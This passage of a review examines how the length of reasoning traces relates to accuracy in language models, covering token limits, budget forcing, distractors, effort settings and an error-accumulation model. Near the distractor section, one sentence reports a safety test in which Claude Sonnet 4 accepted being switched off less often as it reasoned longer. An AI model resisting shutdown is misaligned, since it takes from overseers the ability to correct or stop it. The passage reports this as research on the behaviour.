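All four accuracy peaks are in the shorter half, and DeepScaleR's accuracy on MATH never rises as responses get longer. In every combination of model and test set, the shortest response was correct for more than 60% of questions.

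Shorter traces also tend to be more accurate in larger models. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler test. It sampled 20 traces for each question and compared the accuracy of the shortest, the longest and one chosen at random. The mathematics figures below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the February 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT), with 30 problems each.

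| Model | Mathematics: shortest | Random | Longest | GPQA Diamond: shortest | Random | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Super-49B | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% | 69.1% | 65.1% | 57.6% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 63.7% | 54.5% |
| R1 (May 2025 version) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 63.1% |

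The longest trace did worse than a random one for every model on every test, by 5 to 28 points. The shortest trace beat a random one less consistently, in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and test, and in some of those by only a point or two.

Hassid and colleagues' results fit either an inverted U or a steady decline, because comparing extremes doesn't show what happens in between. If accuracy peaks at the fifth-shortest of 20 traces, the shortest can still beat the average. The researchers also point out that harder questions do need longer reasoning. Their finding is about which of several attempts at the same question to trust, and they built a sampling method on it.

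Lorup's comparison better shows how much length reveals about an ordinary pair of attempts. He sampled three traces for each of 1,276 hard problems and looked at pairs in which one trace was right and the other wrong. The shorter trace was right in 60% of the 387 such pairs, with a confidence interval from 54% to 65%. On a mixed set of 498 problems, the figure for the same model was 54%, with an interval that includes the 50% expected by chance, so shorter traces had no clear advantage there. Only 196 of the hard problems, about 15%, had both right and wrong traces. On the rest, the three traces were all right or all wrong, so length made no difference to whether the answer was right.

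These studies support the falling part of the curve much better than the rising part. R1's results on AIME show both parts. In Su and colleagues' ranking, accuracy rises over at most the first few of ten responses, and in most of Hassid and colleagues' tests, the shortest of 20 traces is right more often than the average trace. Very short traces presumably skip necessary work sometimes, but models that choose their own length seem to run too long more often than they stop too early.

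### A separate peak for each task

Marjanović and colleagues located the optimal length for individual problems. Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, asked what determines it. They tested 15 models on up to ten kinds of task, such as tracking shuffled objects, following directions on a grid and evaluating nested true-or-false expressions, without giving instructions about length. They then grouped the responses by length and found the group with the highest accuracy. Each combination of task and model had its own length at which accuracy peaked, which they call the critical length.

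Six of the models were reasoning models, and the other nine, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, were conventional. Accuracy peaked for both kinds, but at greater lengths for the reasoning models. If the pattern is real, training a model to reason at length can't be its only cause.

Lee and colleagues chose tasks that they could describe as a finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it processes its input. For example, a machine that checks whether the string 00110 contains an even number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd", and takes five steps, one per digit. The researchers varied both the number of steps, $N$, and the number of states, $k$, as separate measures of a problem's complexity. The optimal length rose with the number of steps (average correlation of 0.80 across models) but had little to do with the number of states (0.23).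 This makes sense if a model uses its written reasoning mainly to keep track of where it is in a long process.

The peaks themselves call for more caution. The researchers compared different examples of a task, mostly with one fixed response per example, so a longer response may reflect a harder example. Holding $N$ and $k$ constant reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The main chart also aligns each task's curve at its highest point before averaging, which would produce a peak even if the underlying curves were flat and their highest points were noise. The correlation with $N$ doesn't settle the question either, because longer problems get longer responses at every level of accuracy.

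Their last experiment is better evidence, because its gains would be unlikely if the peaks were pure noise. They predicted the optimal length for new combinations of $N$ and $k$ and discarded responses far from that length. Accuracy among the remaining responses was 2.7 points higher for R1 and 1.2 points higher for OpenAI's o3-mini, but one small Llama model did not improve.

### What a token limit does to the curve

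Every study of this kind sets a maximum length, and a model that reaches it may be cut off before it answers. If the researchers count that as a wrong answer, the longest traces will look less accurate than they are.

Lorup reports the interrupted traces separately, which shows how large the distortion can be. On SuperGPQA, 147 traces finished between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, and 65% of them were right. Another 71 reached the limit, and 41% of those were right when Lorup made the model answer from what it had written. The table shows how merging the two groups changes the curve.

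| Length in tokens | Finished traces only | Interrupted traces added, with forced answers | Interrupted traces added, all scored as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 4,000 to 8,000 | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 16,000 and above | 65% | 57% | 44% |

Among the finished traces, accuracy keeps rising with length. Including the interrupted traces makes the curve an inverted U. The differences between neighbouring rows are small, and the first row has only 38 traces. But the drop in the last column is large and comes entirely from the scoring rule.

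Su and colleagues limited responses to 8,000 tokens. Their distilled model's wrong answers on MATH averaged 6,521 tokens, so many of them probably hit the limit. If the wrong answers that finished were about as long as the correct ones, roughly 70% of the wrong answers were cut off. The real share may be lower, since wrong answers that finish are probably longer than correct ones. Even so, the limit must explain part of the gap between right and wrong answers at the start of this section, and part of the low accuracy of the longest ranks.

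Zhai and colleagues don't explain how they scored traces that reached their 8,192-token limit. The ten length groups include all 450 traces for each model, so they include any that were cut off. The limit seems to have affected the results. The longest group averages 4,525 words for R1 and 4,727 for the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it, which could be close to 8,192 tokens in text full of formulas. Accuracy in those groups is 44% and 24%. The longest group averages 7,074 words for QwQ, with 73% accuracy, and 8,898 words for Qwen3, with 84% accuracy.

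Nearly 9,000 words can't fit into 8,192 tokens, since a word almost always takes at least one token. The limit for Qwen3 must therefore have been higher than stated, and the limit for QwQ probably was too. Zhai and colleagues attribute the contrast between the models to different styles of reasoning, but it could equally have arisen because two models had their longest traces cut off and the other two didn't.

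Hassid and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out every trace that had not finished within 32,768 tokens, because such traces are often stuck in an endless loop. Their longest traces all reached a conclusion and were still wrong much more often than the rest, so a token limit can't fully explain the fall in accuracy. It may explain part of Lorup's 60%. The three traces per problem were each limited to about 64,000 tokens, and 128 traces reached the limit. A trace at the limit is nearly always the longer of its pair. The shorter trace won about 232 pairs and lost about 155, so if the comparison includes the interrupted traces, they could account for a good part of the difference of 77.

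### Long traces as a sign of trouble

Su and colleagues argue that comparing samples of one question holds every other factor constant, but the samples still differ in how well the attempt went. A model can finish early if it finds a good approach early. A bad start makes it more likely both to write a long trace, because it has to keep going, and to end up wrong.

A small example shows how misleading the resulting curve can be. Suppose a model makes one attempt after another at the same question, and each attempt works half the time. When an attempt works, the model recognises this and stops. After four failures it gives up and guesses wrong. Out of 16 traces, the typical result would be:

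| Attempts in the trace | Traces | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 50% |

The longest traces are the least accurate, even though the question is the same in all of them. Every extra attempt still helped. The model gets 15 of 16 right, but would get only 8 right if it had to stop after one attempt. The errors are concentrated in the long traces because those are the ones where earlier attempts had failed.

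Lorup's measurements look much like this. He interrupted each trace every 2,048 tokens and recorded the forced answer, which shows how accurate the model would have been with a smaller budget. On the hard problems, accuracy was 56.7% at about 4,000 tokens, 67.6% at 16,000, 73.2% at 32,000, and 75.7% when he let the interrupted traces continue to as many as 80,000. On a second set of 2,275 problems, it levelled off at around 85% from 24,000 tokens. Some answers may have changed from right to wrong, but on the hard problems more changed from wrong to right.

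This is the same model whose shorter traces were right in 60% of the disagreements. The two results are compatible because the 60% figure comes from comparing a long trace with another attempt that went better, while the budget figures compare it with the same trace cut short. A model in the middle of a difficult trace can't switch to a luckier one without starting again. The budget figures probably overstate the benefit of continuing somewhat, since Lorup notes that a model does better when it concludes naturally than when it is interrupted at the same length.

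In his data, when a hard-problem trace ended in a wrong answer, 59% of the reasoning tokens came after the point from which every forced answer matched the final one. Those tokens can't have caused the error, because the model had already reached it. The earlier tokens could still have caused it, for instance if the model had the right answer at first and then dropped it.

Models' stated confidence also suggests that longer answers are less often right. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, asked reasoning models to state their confidence in each answer and found that they tended to report more confidence after shorter reasoning. For R1 on AIME problems, stated confidence was a good guide to accuracy, with a correct answer rated higher than a wrong one in about 94% of comparisons. Lower confidence after long reasoning is what one would expect if the model had been struggling.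 But easy questions also produce short, confident answers, so difficulty may explain part of this pattern too.

Marjanović and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why R1 fails when its reasoning is very long, with an example of each. The model may start with a wrong approach and keep trying until it gives up, or it may find the correct answer, wrongly reject it while checking, and end with a different one. Stopping earlier could prevent only the second kind of failure, but either kind would make accuracy fall as reasoning gets longer.

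## What happens when a model is made to think longer or shorter?

The comparisons so far don't show whether long reasoning causes errors or whether models write more on problems that are hard for them. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by changing the reasoning length themselves. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple way to do this, called budget forcing.

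A reasoning model writes a special marker when it has finished thinking. To shorten a trace, the software inserts that marker at a token limit, and the model has to answer from what it has written so far. To lengthen a trace, the software replaces the model's marker with the word "Wait", and the model carries on thinking. The software can do this several times. In the paper's example, a model counts the r's in "raspberry", gets 2 and tries to stop. After the added "Wait", it counts again and gets 3.

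Muennighoff and colleagues tested the method on s1-32B, a conventional Qwen model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Adding "Wait" raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57% (15 to 17 of the 30 problems). The gains levelled off by the sixth insertion, and removing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

### Adding "Wait" many times

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) took the method much further. They tested three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. In the main experiment they kept adding "Wait", with no limit except the models' maximum of about 32,000 tokens. The table shows the smallest model's results on GSM8K.

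| Average reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 385 (no intervention) | 82.2% |
| 1,100 | 87.3% |
| 15,980 | 70.3% |

Accuracy rose and then fell for all three models on all three test sets. GSM8K is large enough that neither the rise nor the fall there is likely to be chance. On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose 1.5 points at first, but fell to 78.3% by about 16,000 tokens, compared with 83.2% without intervention.

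Difficulty can't explain this curve, because the model and the questions are the same at every point. Bad luck early in a trace can't explain it either, because the researchers set each trace's length. Forcing these models to keep thinking therefore lowered their accuracy.

One of the paper's examples is a question about Josh, who buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs that raise its value by 150%. The model correctly calculated a profit of $70,000 and gave the same answer after 5,000 tokens, but after 12,000 tokens it answered that Josh had lost $10,000.

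Ghosal and colleagues also ran a version in which every trace had exactly the same number of tokens. Accuracy fell there too, but this design can stop the model in the middle of a calculation. When asked to simplify √242, the model gave the right answer, 11√2, after 256 tokens. In the 2,048-token version, it was factorising 242 again when the limit cut it off at "242 = 2 *", and its final answer was 2. The interruption probably caused that error, rather than too much thinking.

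### The scattered-answers account

Ghosal and colleagues explain the curve by the spread of a model's answers. They argue that each "Wait" makes the final answer more variable, which first helps and then hurts. To illustrate this they treat answers as points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with spread $s$, and the reward follows another bell curve of width $w$, centred on the correct answer. If the two centres are a distance $d$ apart, the average reward is

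$$\frac{e^{-d^2/(2v)}}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}, \quad \text{where } v = s^2 + w^2$$

Suppose the model's answers centre on a point 3 units from the correct one, and the reward has a width of 1. With a spread of 1, few answers land near the correct one, and the average reward is 0.030. With a spread of 2.8, more do, and the average reward rises to 0.081. With a spread of 10, the answers are so scattered that fewer land near the correct one, and the average reward falls to 0.038. The model gets no better at the problem in this example, which is why Ghosal and colleagues call the early gains an illusion.

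In this formula, the reward peaks where $s^2 = d^2 - w^2$, so more spread helps only if the centre of the model's answers is further from the correct answer than the width of the reward. If the model's answers are centred on the correct answer, any extra spread lowers the reward.

This makes the account a poor fit for the early gain on GSM8K. The model was already right 82% of the time, so on most questions extra spread could only lower accuracy. The gain would have to come from the remaining questions, where the picture of a line is misleading because an answer that is off by one is still marked wrong, and scattering guesses around a wrong number would rarely hit the right one. A simpler explanation is that the first "Wait" or two let the model correct some mistakes, as in the raspberry example.

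The account is more plausible for the later decline, and a measurement by Ghosal and colleagues supports it. After each "Wait", they sampled several final answers from the same trace and calculated their entropy, a measure of how varied the answers were. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the average trace grew from 385 tokens to 6,136. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 3.0.

These entropy values look too high to reflect only disagreement among final answers. On MATH-500, accuracy was still 78.3% when entropy reached 3.0. If that entropy came only from the final answers, the wrong 22% would have to be spread over more than a thousand different answers per question. The measurement may therefore also include differences in the wording of replies. Entropy clearly rose with forced thinking, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise was real disagreement.

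### Does an inserted "Wait" resemble natural reasoning?

When a reasoning model writes "wait" by itself, the preceding text has made that word likely, often because two results don't match. An inserted "Wait" comes where the model's own probabilities favored stopping, so the model has to continue even though there may be nothing to reconsider.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) examines what models do in that position. The table shows results for four models on AIME 2024, averaged over repeated runs.

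| Model | Accuracy at first | Accuracy after two "Wait"s | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

Most answers stayed the same, and often the whole response did. After the second "Wait", R1-Distill-32B repeated its previous response word for word 56% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3 did so 87% of the time. The answers that did change sometimes went back and forth. With one "Wait", s1 solved one AIME problem and missed another, and with two it missed the first and solved the second. These changes matter because the original gain for s1 was only two problems.

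Budget forcing interrupts the model inside its reasoning trace. For the models in the table, Wu instead added "Wait" after the complete response and sent the whole conversation back, which may encourage more repetition.

He also argues that most of the apparent benefit of longer thinking in these experiments comes from cutting traces short, the other half of the method. All four models he tested this way lost accuracy as he lowered the token limit. The two conventional Qwen models began to lose correct answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed, while s1 could still answer correctly with a third of its usual output. A rising curve of this kind shows that a model does worse when it has to answer early, but not that thinking longer than usual would improve its normal performance.

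Reasoning that grows longer through reinforcement learning differs from reasoning extended by adding "Wait". DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces grew as training rewarded correct answers, so the model was learning how to use the extra text. A model made to continue by repeatedly adding "Wait" has had no such training. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to reason within about 4,000 tokens, then added "Wait" to make it continue. The model used more tokens "without restoring test-time scaling".

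The decline may also depend on how much of its earlier reasoning the model can see. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) suggest that repeated and contradictory attempts overload the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. They let two models distilled from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, keep thinking but showed them only the question, their first attempt and the shortest of the later ones. They report that accuracy stayed stable over a wide range of lengths and exceeded the best that budget forcing achieved. If their explanation is right, forced thinking lowers accuracy largely because old attempts build up in the trace, and the number of tokens matters less. However, their rule also favours short attempts, which tend to be better, so the gain may not come only from hiding old text.

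Ghosal's experiment is therefore strong evidence about the effects of forcing small distilled models to keep thinking, but weaker evidence about models that stop on their own.

### Training models to different lengths

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing length through training. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics to train several versions of each of three small models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. Versions of the same model had the same training questions, number of training steps and cap of 16,000 tokens per response. They differed mainly in how strongly the training favoured short answers. The researchers also trained versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on programming.

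Each version then answered test questions at whatever length it had learned to use. Nohara and colleagues sampled 64 answers to every AIME problem, which makes the averages much steadier than they would be with one answer to each of the 30 problems.

The clearest result is for Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best version scored 24.7% with an average of about 6,600 tokens, while the version with no length penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B also did best at an intermediate length on all four mathematics sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and AMC, another American competition) and on the programming tests. The penalised versions of Qwen3-1.7B showed a less pronounced peak in accuracy on three of the four mathematics sets, but the version with no penalty matched or slightly beat the best of them, so ordinary training didn't make that model's answers too long.

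Nohara and colleagues tested two other explanations for the curve on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The first was that versions that write short answers had learned less, because they process fewer tokens in the same number of training steps. After equal training time, the short-answer versions had completed more steps but still did worse. The second was that the versions with the longest answers were reaching the token limit in testing. Doubling that limit from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens left the curve unchanged, and nearly as many responses hit the new limit as the old one.

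The second check rules out the possibility that accuracy fell because responses needed a little more space. But a response that hasn't finished after 64,000 tokens is probably stuck in a loop, and raising the limit wouldn't help. If the versions with longer answers looped more often, that could explain part of the fall in accuracy. Excluding unfinished responses, as Hassid and colleagues did, would have settled this.

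The size of the peak is also uncertain. Each point on the curve comes from one version of a model, and reinforcement learning can produce different results when repeated. The 24.7% is the highest of several results on the same 30 problems, so some of its lead may be luck.

### When the most common answer is right and single answers are not

Nohara and colleagues then asked why accuracy fell. Longer reasoning could lead a model to favour the wrong answer more often. Or the model could still favour the right answer, but give it less consistently. To find out, they grouped the samples for each question by their final answer and found the most common one. They measured how often that answer was correct, and what share of samples gave something else. They call this share mode leakage:

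$$\text{mode leakage} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - p_q^{\text{mode}}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions and $p_q^{\text{mode}}$ is the share of samples that give the most common answer to question $q$. A leakage of 40% means that, on average, four in ten samples for a question give a different answer from the most common one.

Suppose two versions of a model each answer two questions many times:

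| | Version with shorter answers | Version with longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question A: share of correct answers | 60% | 45% |
| Question A: share of the commonest wrong answer | 25% | 20% |
| Question B: share of correct answers | 30% | 35% |
| Question B: share of the commonest wrong answer | 50% | 30% |
| Average accuracy of a single answer | 45% | 40% |
| Questions where the most common answer is right | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
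| Mode leakage | 45% | 60% |

On question A, the share of correct answers falls from 60% to 45%, but the correct answer is still the most common because the wrong ones are scattered. On question B, the correct answer overtakes a wrong one. The longer version does worse if a user asks each question once, but better if the user samples many answers and takes the most common one.

Nohara and colleagues found this pattern in most of their tests. As answers got longer, the most common answer was right on more questions, even where the accuracy of single answers levelled off or fell. Leakage also rose in the long versions.

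This partly supports Ghosal's account, because answers scatter when reasoning gets long, but it contradicts the idea that scattering also produces the early gains. In three of the four combinations of model and test that Nohara and colleagues examine most closely, leakage was lowest near the length with the highest accuracy and higher at shorter and longer lengths. So answers became more consistent as they got longer on the rising part of the curve. The most common answer also improved, so longer training responses went with better problem-solving, which extra randomness alone would not produce.

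It also helps explain why several traces can be a better use of tokens than one long one. Ghosal and colleagues gave their smallest model 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question. Compared with normal thinking, using them all on one forced trace lowered accuracy by about 12 points, while dividing them among separate traces and taking the most common answer raised it by about 10.

AIME 2025 is the exception. Accuracy there rose with length over the whole range for two of the models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.3% to 21.5% for Qwen3-4B-Base. Nohara and colleagues note that it was the hardest of their mathematics sets, so the best length may be longer than any they trained the models to produce. That is reasonable, but the same explanation could be given for any curve that doesn't turn down. Oddly, Qwen3-4B-Base also peaked at 6,600 tokens on AIME 2024 but showed no peak on AIME 2025.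 Either the optimal length varies a lot between similar exams, or the 2024 peak is less reliable than it looks.

All three models have 4 billion parameters or fewer, and none could write more than 16,000 tokens per response in training. Much larger models with longer limits might behave differently.

### Irrelevant information

Researchers can also write questions on which extra reasoning is likely to mislead a model. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) wrote simple counting questions, 2,500 with mathematical distractors and 2,500 with Python code, each with one to five distractors. A prompt might start by mentioning an apple and an orange, continue with irrelevant probabilities or code, and end by asking how many fruits there are, and the answer is always 2.

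The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled tests, they asked for more or less reasoning with a token budget and phrases such as "think harder", or with the effort setting of OpenAI's models. In the natural tests, they let the model choose the length, sampled five responses to each question and sorted them by length.

Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As its reasoning budget increased, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with mathematical distractors and to about 80% with code distractors. In their reasoning traces, models often considered the simple answer, then went back to the distractors and tried to use every number in the prompt. Because the researchers set the budget, this is good evidence that more reasoning hurt Opus 4 on these questions. However, the model may take a request to think harder as a sign that the question is difficult.

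Other models behaved differently. OpenAI's o3 was stable with mathematical distractors and improved with higher effort when the distractors were code. With five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the natural tests, but not when it was asked for more reasoning. The fall therefore looks more like the pattern in the previous section, where a model that has gone wrong writes more, than like harm from the length itself.

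Familiar wording also misled models. Gema and colleagues wrote questions that resemble famous puzzles but have trivial answers. One mentions a room in which two people probably share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and applied its mathematics. Oddly, o3 did better when these questions contained more distractors, perhaps because the puzzle was then harder to recognise.

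In another test, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on hours of study, the best predictor of the real grades, and more on sleep and stress. Adding a few examples of other students with their grades to the prompt largely fixed this. Longer reasoning did harm here because the prompt lacked evidence, which allowed the model to reason its way to plausible but wrong connections.

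These unusual questions were chosen to reveal the problem. On GSM8K and other standard arithmetic sets, Gema and colleagues found that models kept their high accuracy with extended reasoning, whereas Ghosal and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K fell. The most likely reasons for the difference are that Gema's group mostly tested larger models and asked for more reasoning instead of preventing the models from stopping.

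Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. With more reasoning, the share of answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Most of their other safety tests showed flat or noisy trends.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested distractors on a wider range of tasks, including science questions, document search and customer-service tools. They added random documents, unrelated chat histories or misleading text that resembled the question. With the misleading text, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score across 11 test sets fell from 77.8 to 48.0. On AIME 2025, the May 2025 version of R1 had its score fall from 76.0% to 41.4%, while GPT-OSS-120B's score fell only from 93.0% to 90.0%.

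The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more tokens the models used and the less accurate they were. The results show that distractors remain a serious problem for newer models. Lee, Jo and colleagues call the pattern inverse scaling, meaning that more computation leads to worse results. But a confusing distractor could cause both the extra reasoning and the errors, so the study doesn't show that the same models would do better if they thought less.

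### Effort settings in commercial models

Most users of commercial models can't insert words into a trace, but they can choose an effort setting. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, GPT-5 and the o-series models gained nothing from higher effort on tasks such as sorting a list, adding numbers, finding a median and counting even numbers. These tasks may require so little reasoning from a strong model that low effort is already enough.

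Cutting reasoning short on the same kind of task can still lower accuracy. *LLMTHINKBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's Phi-4 models on an earlier version of the benchmark. The conventional Phi-4 scored 78.9% with an average of 378 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 69.5% with no tight limit and 44.3% when limited to 1,024 tokens. The model had learned to write long traces, and a low limit doesn't make such a model concise, so many of its traces were probably cut off before they reached an answer.

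On harder tasks, the first increase in effort can raise accuracy substantially. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared GPT-5 at its minimal setting, which used no reasoning tokens, with GPT-5 thinking normally. Accuracy rose from 20.1% to 41.4% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. On FRAMES, where each question requires several facts, it rose from 14.6% to 64.9% with an average of only 675 reasoning tokens.

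Some of that gain may come from a greater willingness to answer. At the minimal setting, GPT-5 gave correct answers to 14.6% of FRAMES questions and false ones to 10.4%, which suggests that it declined to answer most of the remaining 75%. With thinking, that remainder shrank to about 20%. But most of the additional answers were right, since correct answers increased by 50 points and false ones by 5.

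Higher settings beyond that point bring less consistent gains. Gema and colleagues tested o3 at low, medium and high effort on logic puzzles in which the model works out who lives where from a list of clues. Accuracy rose with effort on the largest puzzles, which had no distracting clues, but showed no clear trend on most of the smaller ones. Similarly, Wani and colleagues found a negligible gain for GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort.

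None of these effort comparisons shows the steep fall in accuracy that Ghosal and colleagues produced by repeatedly adding "Wait". This may be partly because a model on high effort can still stop when it has finished, whereas budget forcing makes it continue.

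## Do errors accumulate as the chain grows?

One explanation for the falling side of the inverted-U curve is that mistakes accumulate. If a model has to get every step right, a chain with more steps gives it more chances to fail. In *When More is Less*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) express this idea in a formula that balances the extra chances of failure against the benefit of splitting a problem into easier steps. The best number of steps is a compromise between a few hard steps and many easy ones.

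### A formula for the trade-off

Their main example is a long sum. A model can work out 1+2+3+4+5+6+7 in six steps of one addition each, or in two steps of three additions each. If it splits a problem into $N$ equal steps, its chance of a correct final answer is

$$A(N) = a\left[(1-s)\left(1-\frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N$$

- $T$ is the size of the problem, counted in operations. The sum above has six.
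- $M$ is the model's capability, the number of operations at which a single step becomes too much for it.
- $T/(NM)$ is the chance of getting a step's answer wrong. Each step contains $T/N$ operations, and the risk rises in proportion to that number.
- $s$ is the chance of setting up a step wrongly, for instance by copying the wrong part of the sum. Wu and colleagues assume that it grows with the size of the whole problem but not with the number of steps.
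- $a$ covers copying mistakes that are equally likely however the model splits the work. It changes the height of the curve but not the position of the peak.

The expression in square brackets is the chance that one step is correct. The formula raises it to the power $N$ because all $N$ steps have to be correct.

Suppose $a$ is 1, $s$ is 0.01 and $T/M$ is 0.5, so the problem is half as large as the model's limit for a single step.

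| Steps | Chance that one step goes right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| 2 | 74.3% | 55.1% |
| 4 | 86.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 94.1% | 54.1% |
| 20 | 96.5% | 49.3% |
| 50 | 98.0% | 36.6% |

Each step becomes more reliable all the way down the table, but after about four steps the improvement no longer makes up for the greater number of steps. The exact peak is at

$$N^* = \frac{T}{M}\cdot\frac{Z}{Z+1}, \quad \text{where } Z = W_{-1}\left(-\frac{1-s}{e}\right)$$

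Here $e$ is about 2.718, and $W_{-1}$ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which gives the number $w$ for which $we^w$ equals the value in brackets. In the example, $Z$ is about −1.149 and $N^*$ about 3.9.

When $s$ is small, the optimal number of steps is close to $\frac{T}{M}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2s}}\right)$. A more capable model has a larger $M$ and needs fewer steps. Wu and colleagues prove that a larger problem needs more steps, although the number grows less than proportionally with $T$ because $s$ also rises with $T$.

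The falling side of the curve comes entirely from $s$, the fixed risk added by each step. If $s$ were zero, accuracy in the example would climb from 50% towards 60.7% and never fall, because halving the size of a step also halves its risk. In the proof, the fixed risk is tiny, since each extra step gives the model just one more symbol to copy. The peak is sensitive to $s$. With $s$ at 0.1% instead of 1%, the optimal length would be between 11 and 12 steps.

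### Sums of a known size

Wu and colleagues tested the formula on versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 5 to 9 layers. They trained these models on sums of 12 to 80 additions in which only the last digit of each result counts. A marker after the question specified how many additions the model should do per step, so the researchers could change the number of steps without changing the problem.

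Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps increased. The peak came at longer chains for larger sums and at shorter chains for models with more layers, as the formula predicts. The best number of additions per step also grew with the size of the sum, so harder problems called for bigger steps as well as more of them. For sums of 24 additions, one GPT-2 model had these results:

| Steps | Additions per step, at most | Accuracy |
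|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 96% |
| 6 | 4 | 95% |
| 8 | 3 | 94% |
| 12 | 2 | 89% |
| 24 | 1 | 68% |

This is clean evidence that cutting a solution too finely can lower accuracy, since neither harder problems nor bad starts can explain the fall.

The size of the fall fits the formula less well. For accuracy to drop from 96% to 68%, each of the 19 extra steps would need an error risk of at least 1.8%. But a model with that risk could get at most 91% of the sums right in five steps, not the observed 96%. With about 100 test questions per setting, chance could explain the gap. Another reason may be that $s$ isn't constant. The training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text, was about three times higher for setting up the smallest steps than for setting up the largest. Wu and colleagues ignore this difference because the loss for the answers varied far more, by a factor of about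 10,000.

They also trained a 6-layer model only on solutions of the best length for its size. On these sums, it did better than a 9-layer model trained on solutions of mixed lengths.

### Competition problems

The other test used conventional Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on the hardest level of MATH. Wu and colleagues showed the models worked examples at three levels of complexity and sampled 20 solutions per question at each level, for a total of 60. They avoided asking for a certain number of steps, which can produce padding, and using a token limit, which can cut solutions off. They counted each line of a solution as a step.

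The optimal length fell from 14 steps for the smallest model to 4 for the largest. For the 72-billion-parameter model, accuracy was up to 40 percentage points higher at the optimal length than at the longest one. Results on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, followed similar trends.

These comparisons pool 30 questions per model, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the questions differ between solution lengths. The longest solutions probably come mostly from the hardest questions, so the 40-point gap has the same problem as the pooled curves for reasoning models. The optimal lengths are also approximate because the researchers grouped solutions into bins five lines wide.

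In a separate analysis, Wu and colleagues found the chain length with the highest accuracy for each of 100 questions and compared it with the question's difficulty, measured by how often the model got it wrong. Harder questions tended to have longer optimal lengths, with a correlation of 0.57 for the smallest Qwen model and between 0.30 and 0.47 for four larger Qwen and Llama models.

I suspect part of this correlation comes from the method. Sixty solutions spread over many lengths leave only a few at each length, so the apparent best length on a hard question may rest on one lucky answer. On an easy question, solutions of several lengths may all be right, and Wu and colleagues don't explain how they chose among them. If they took the shortest, easy questions would get short optimal lengths automatically.

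### When the model can repair a mistake

The formula assumes that one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Wu and colleagues don't model checking and backtracking separately, and treat them as further ways of splitting up a problem. But in the formula, a step spent checking earlier work can't correct an earlier mistake. An extension in their appendix lets the risk of error vary from step to step, but it shows only that an upper limit on accuracy rises and falls, and accuracy itself may not follow the same pattern.

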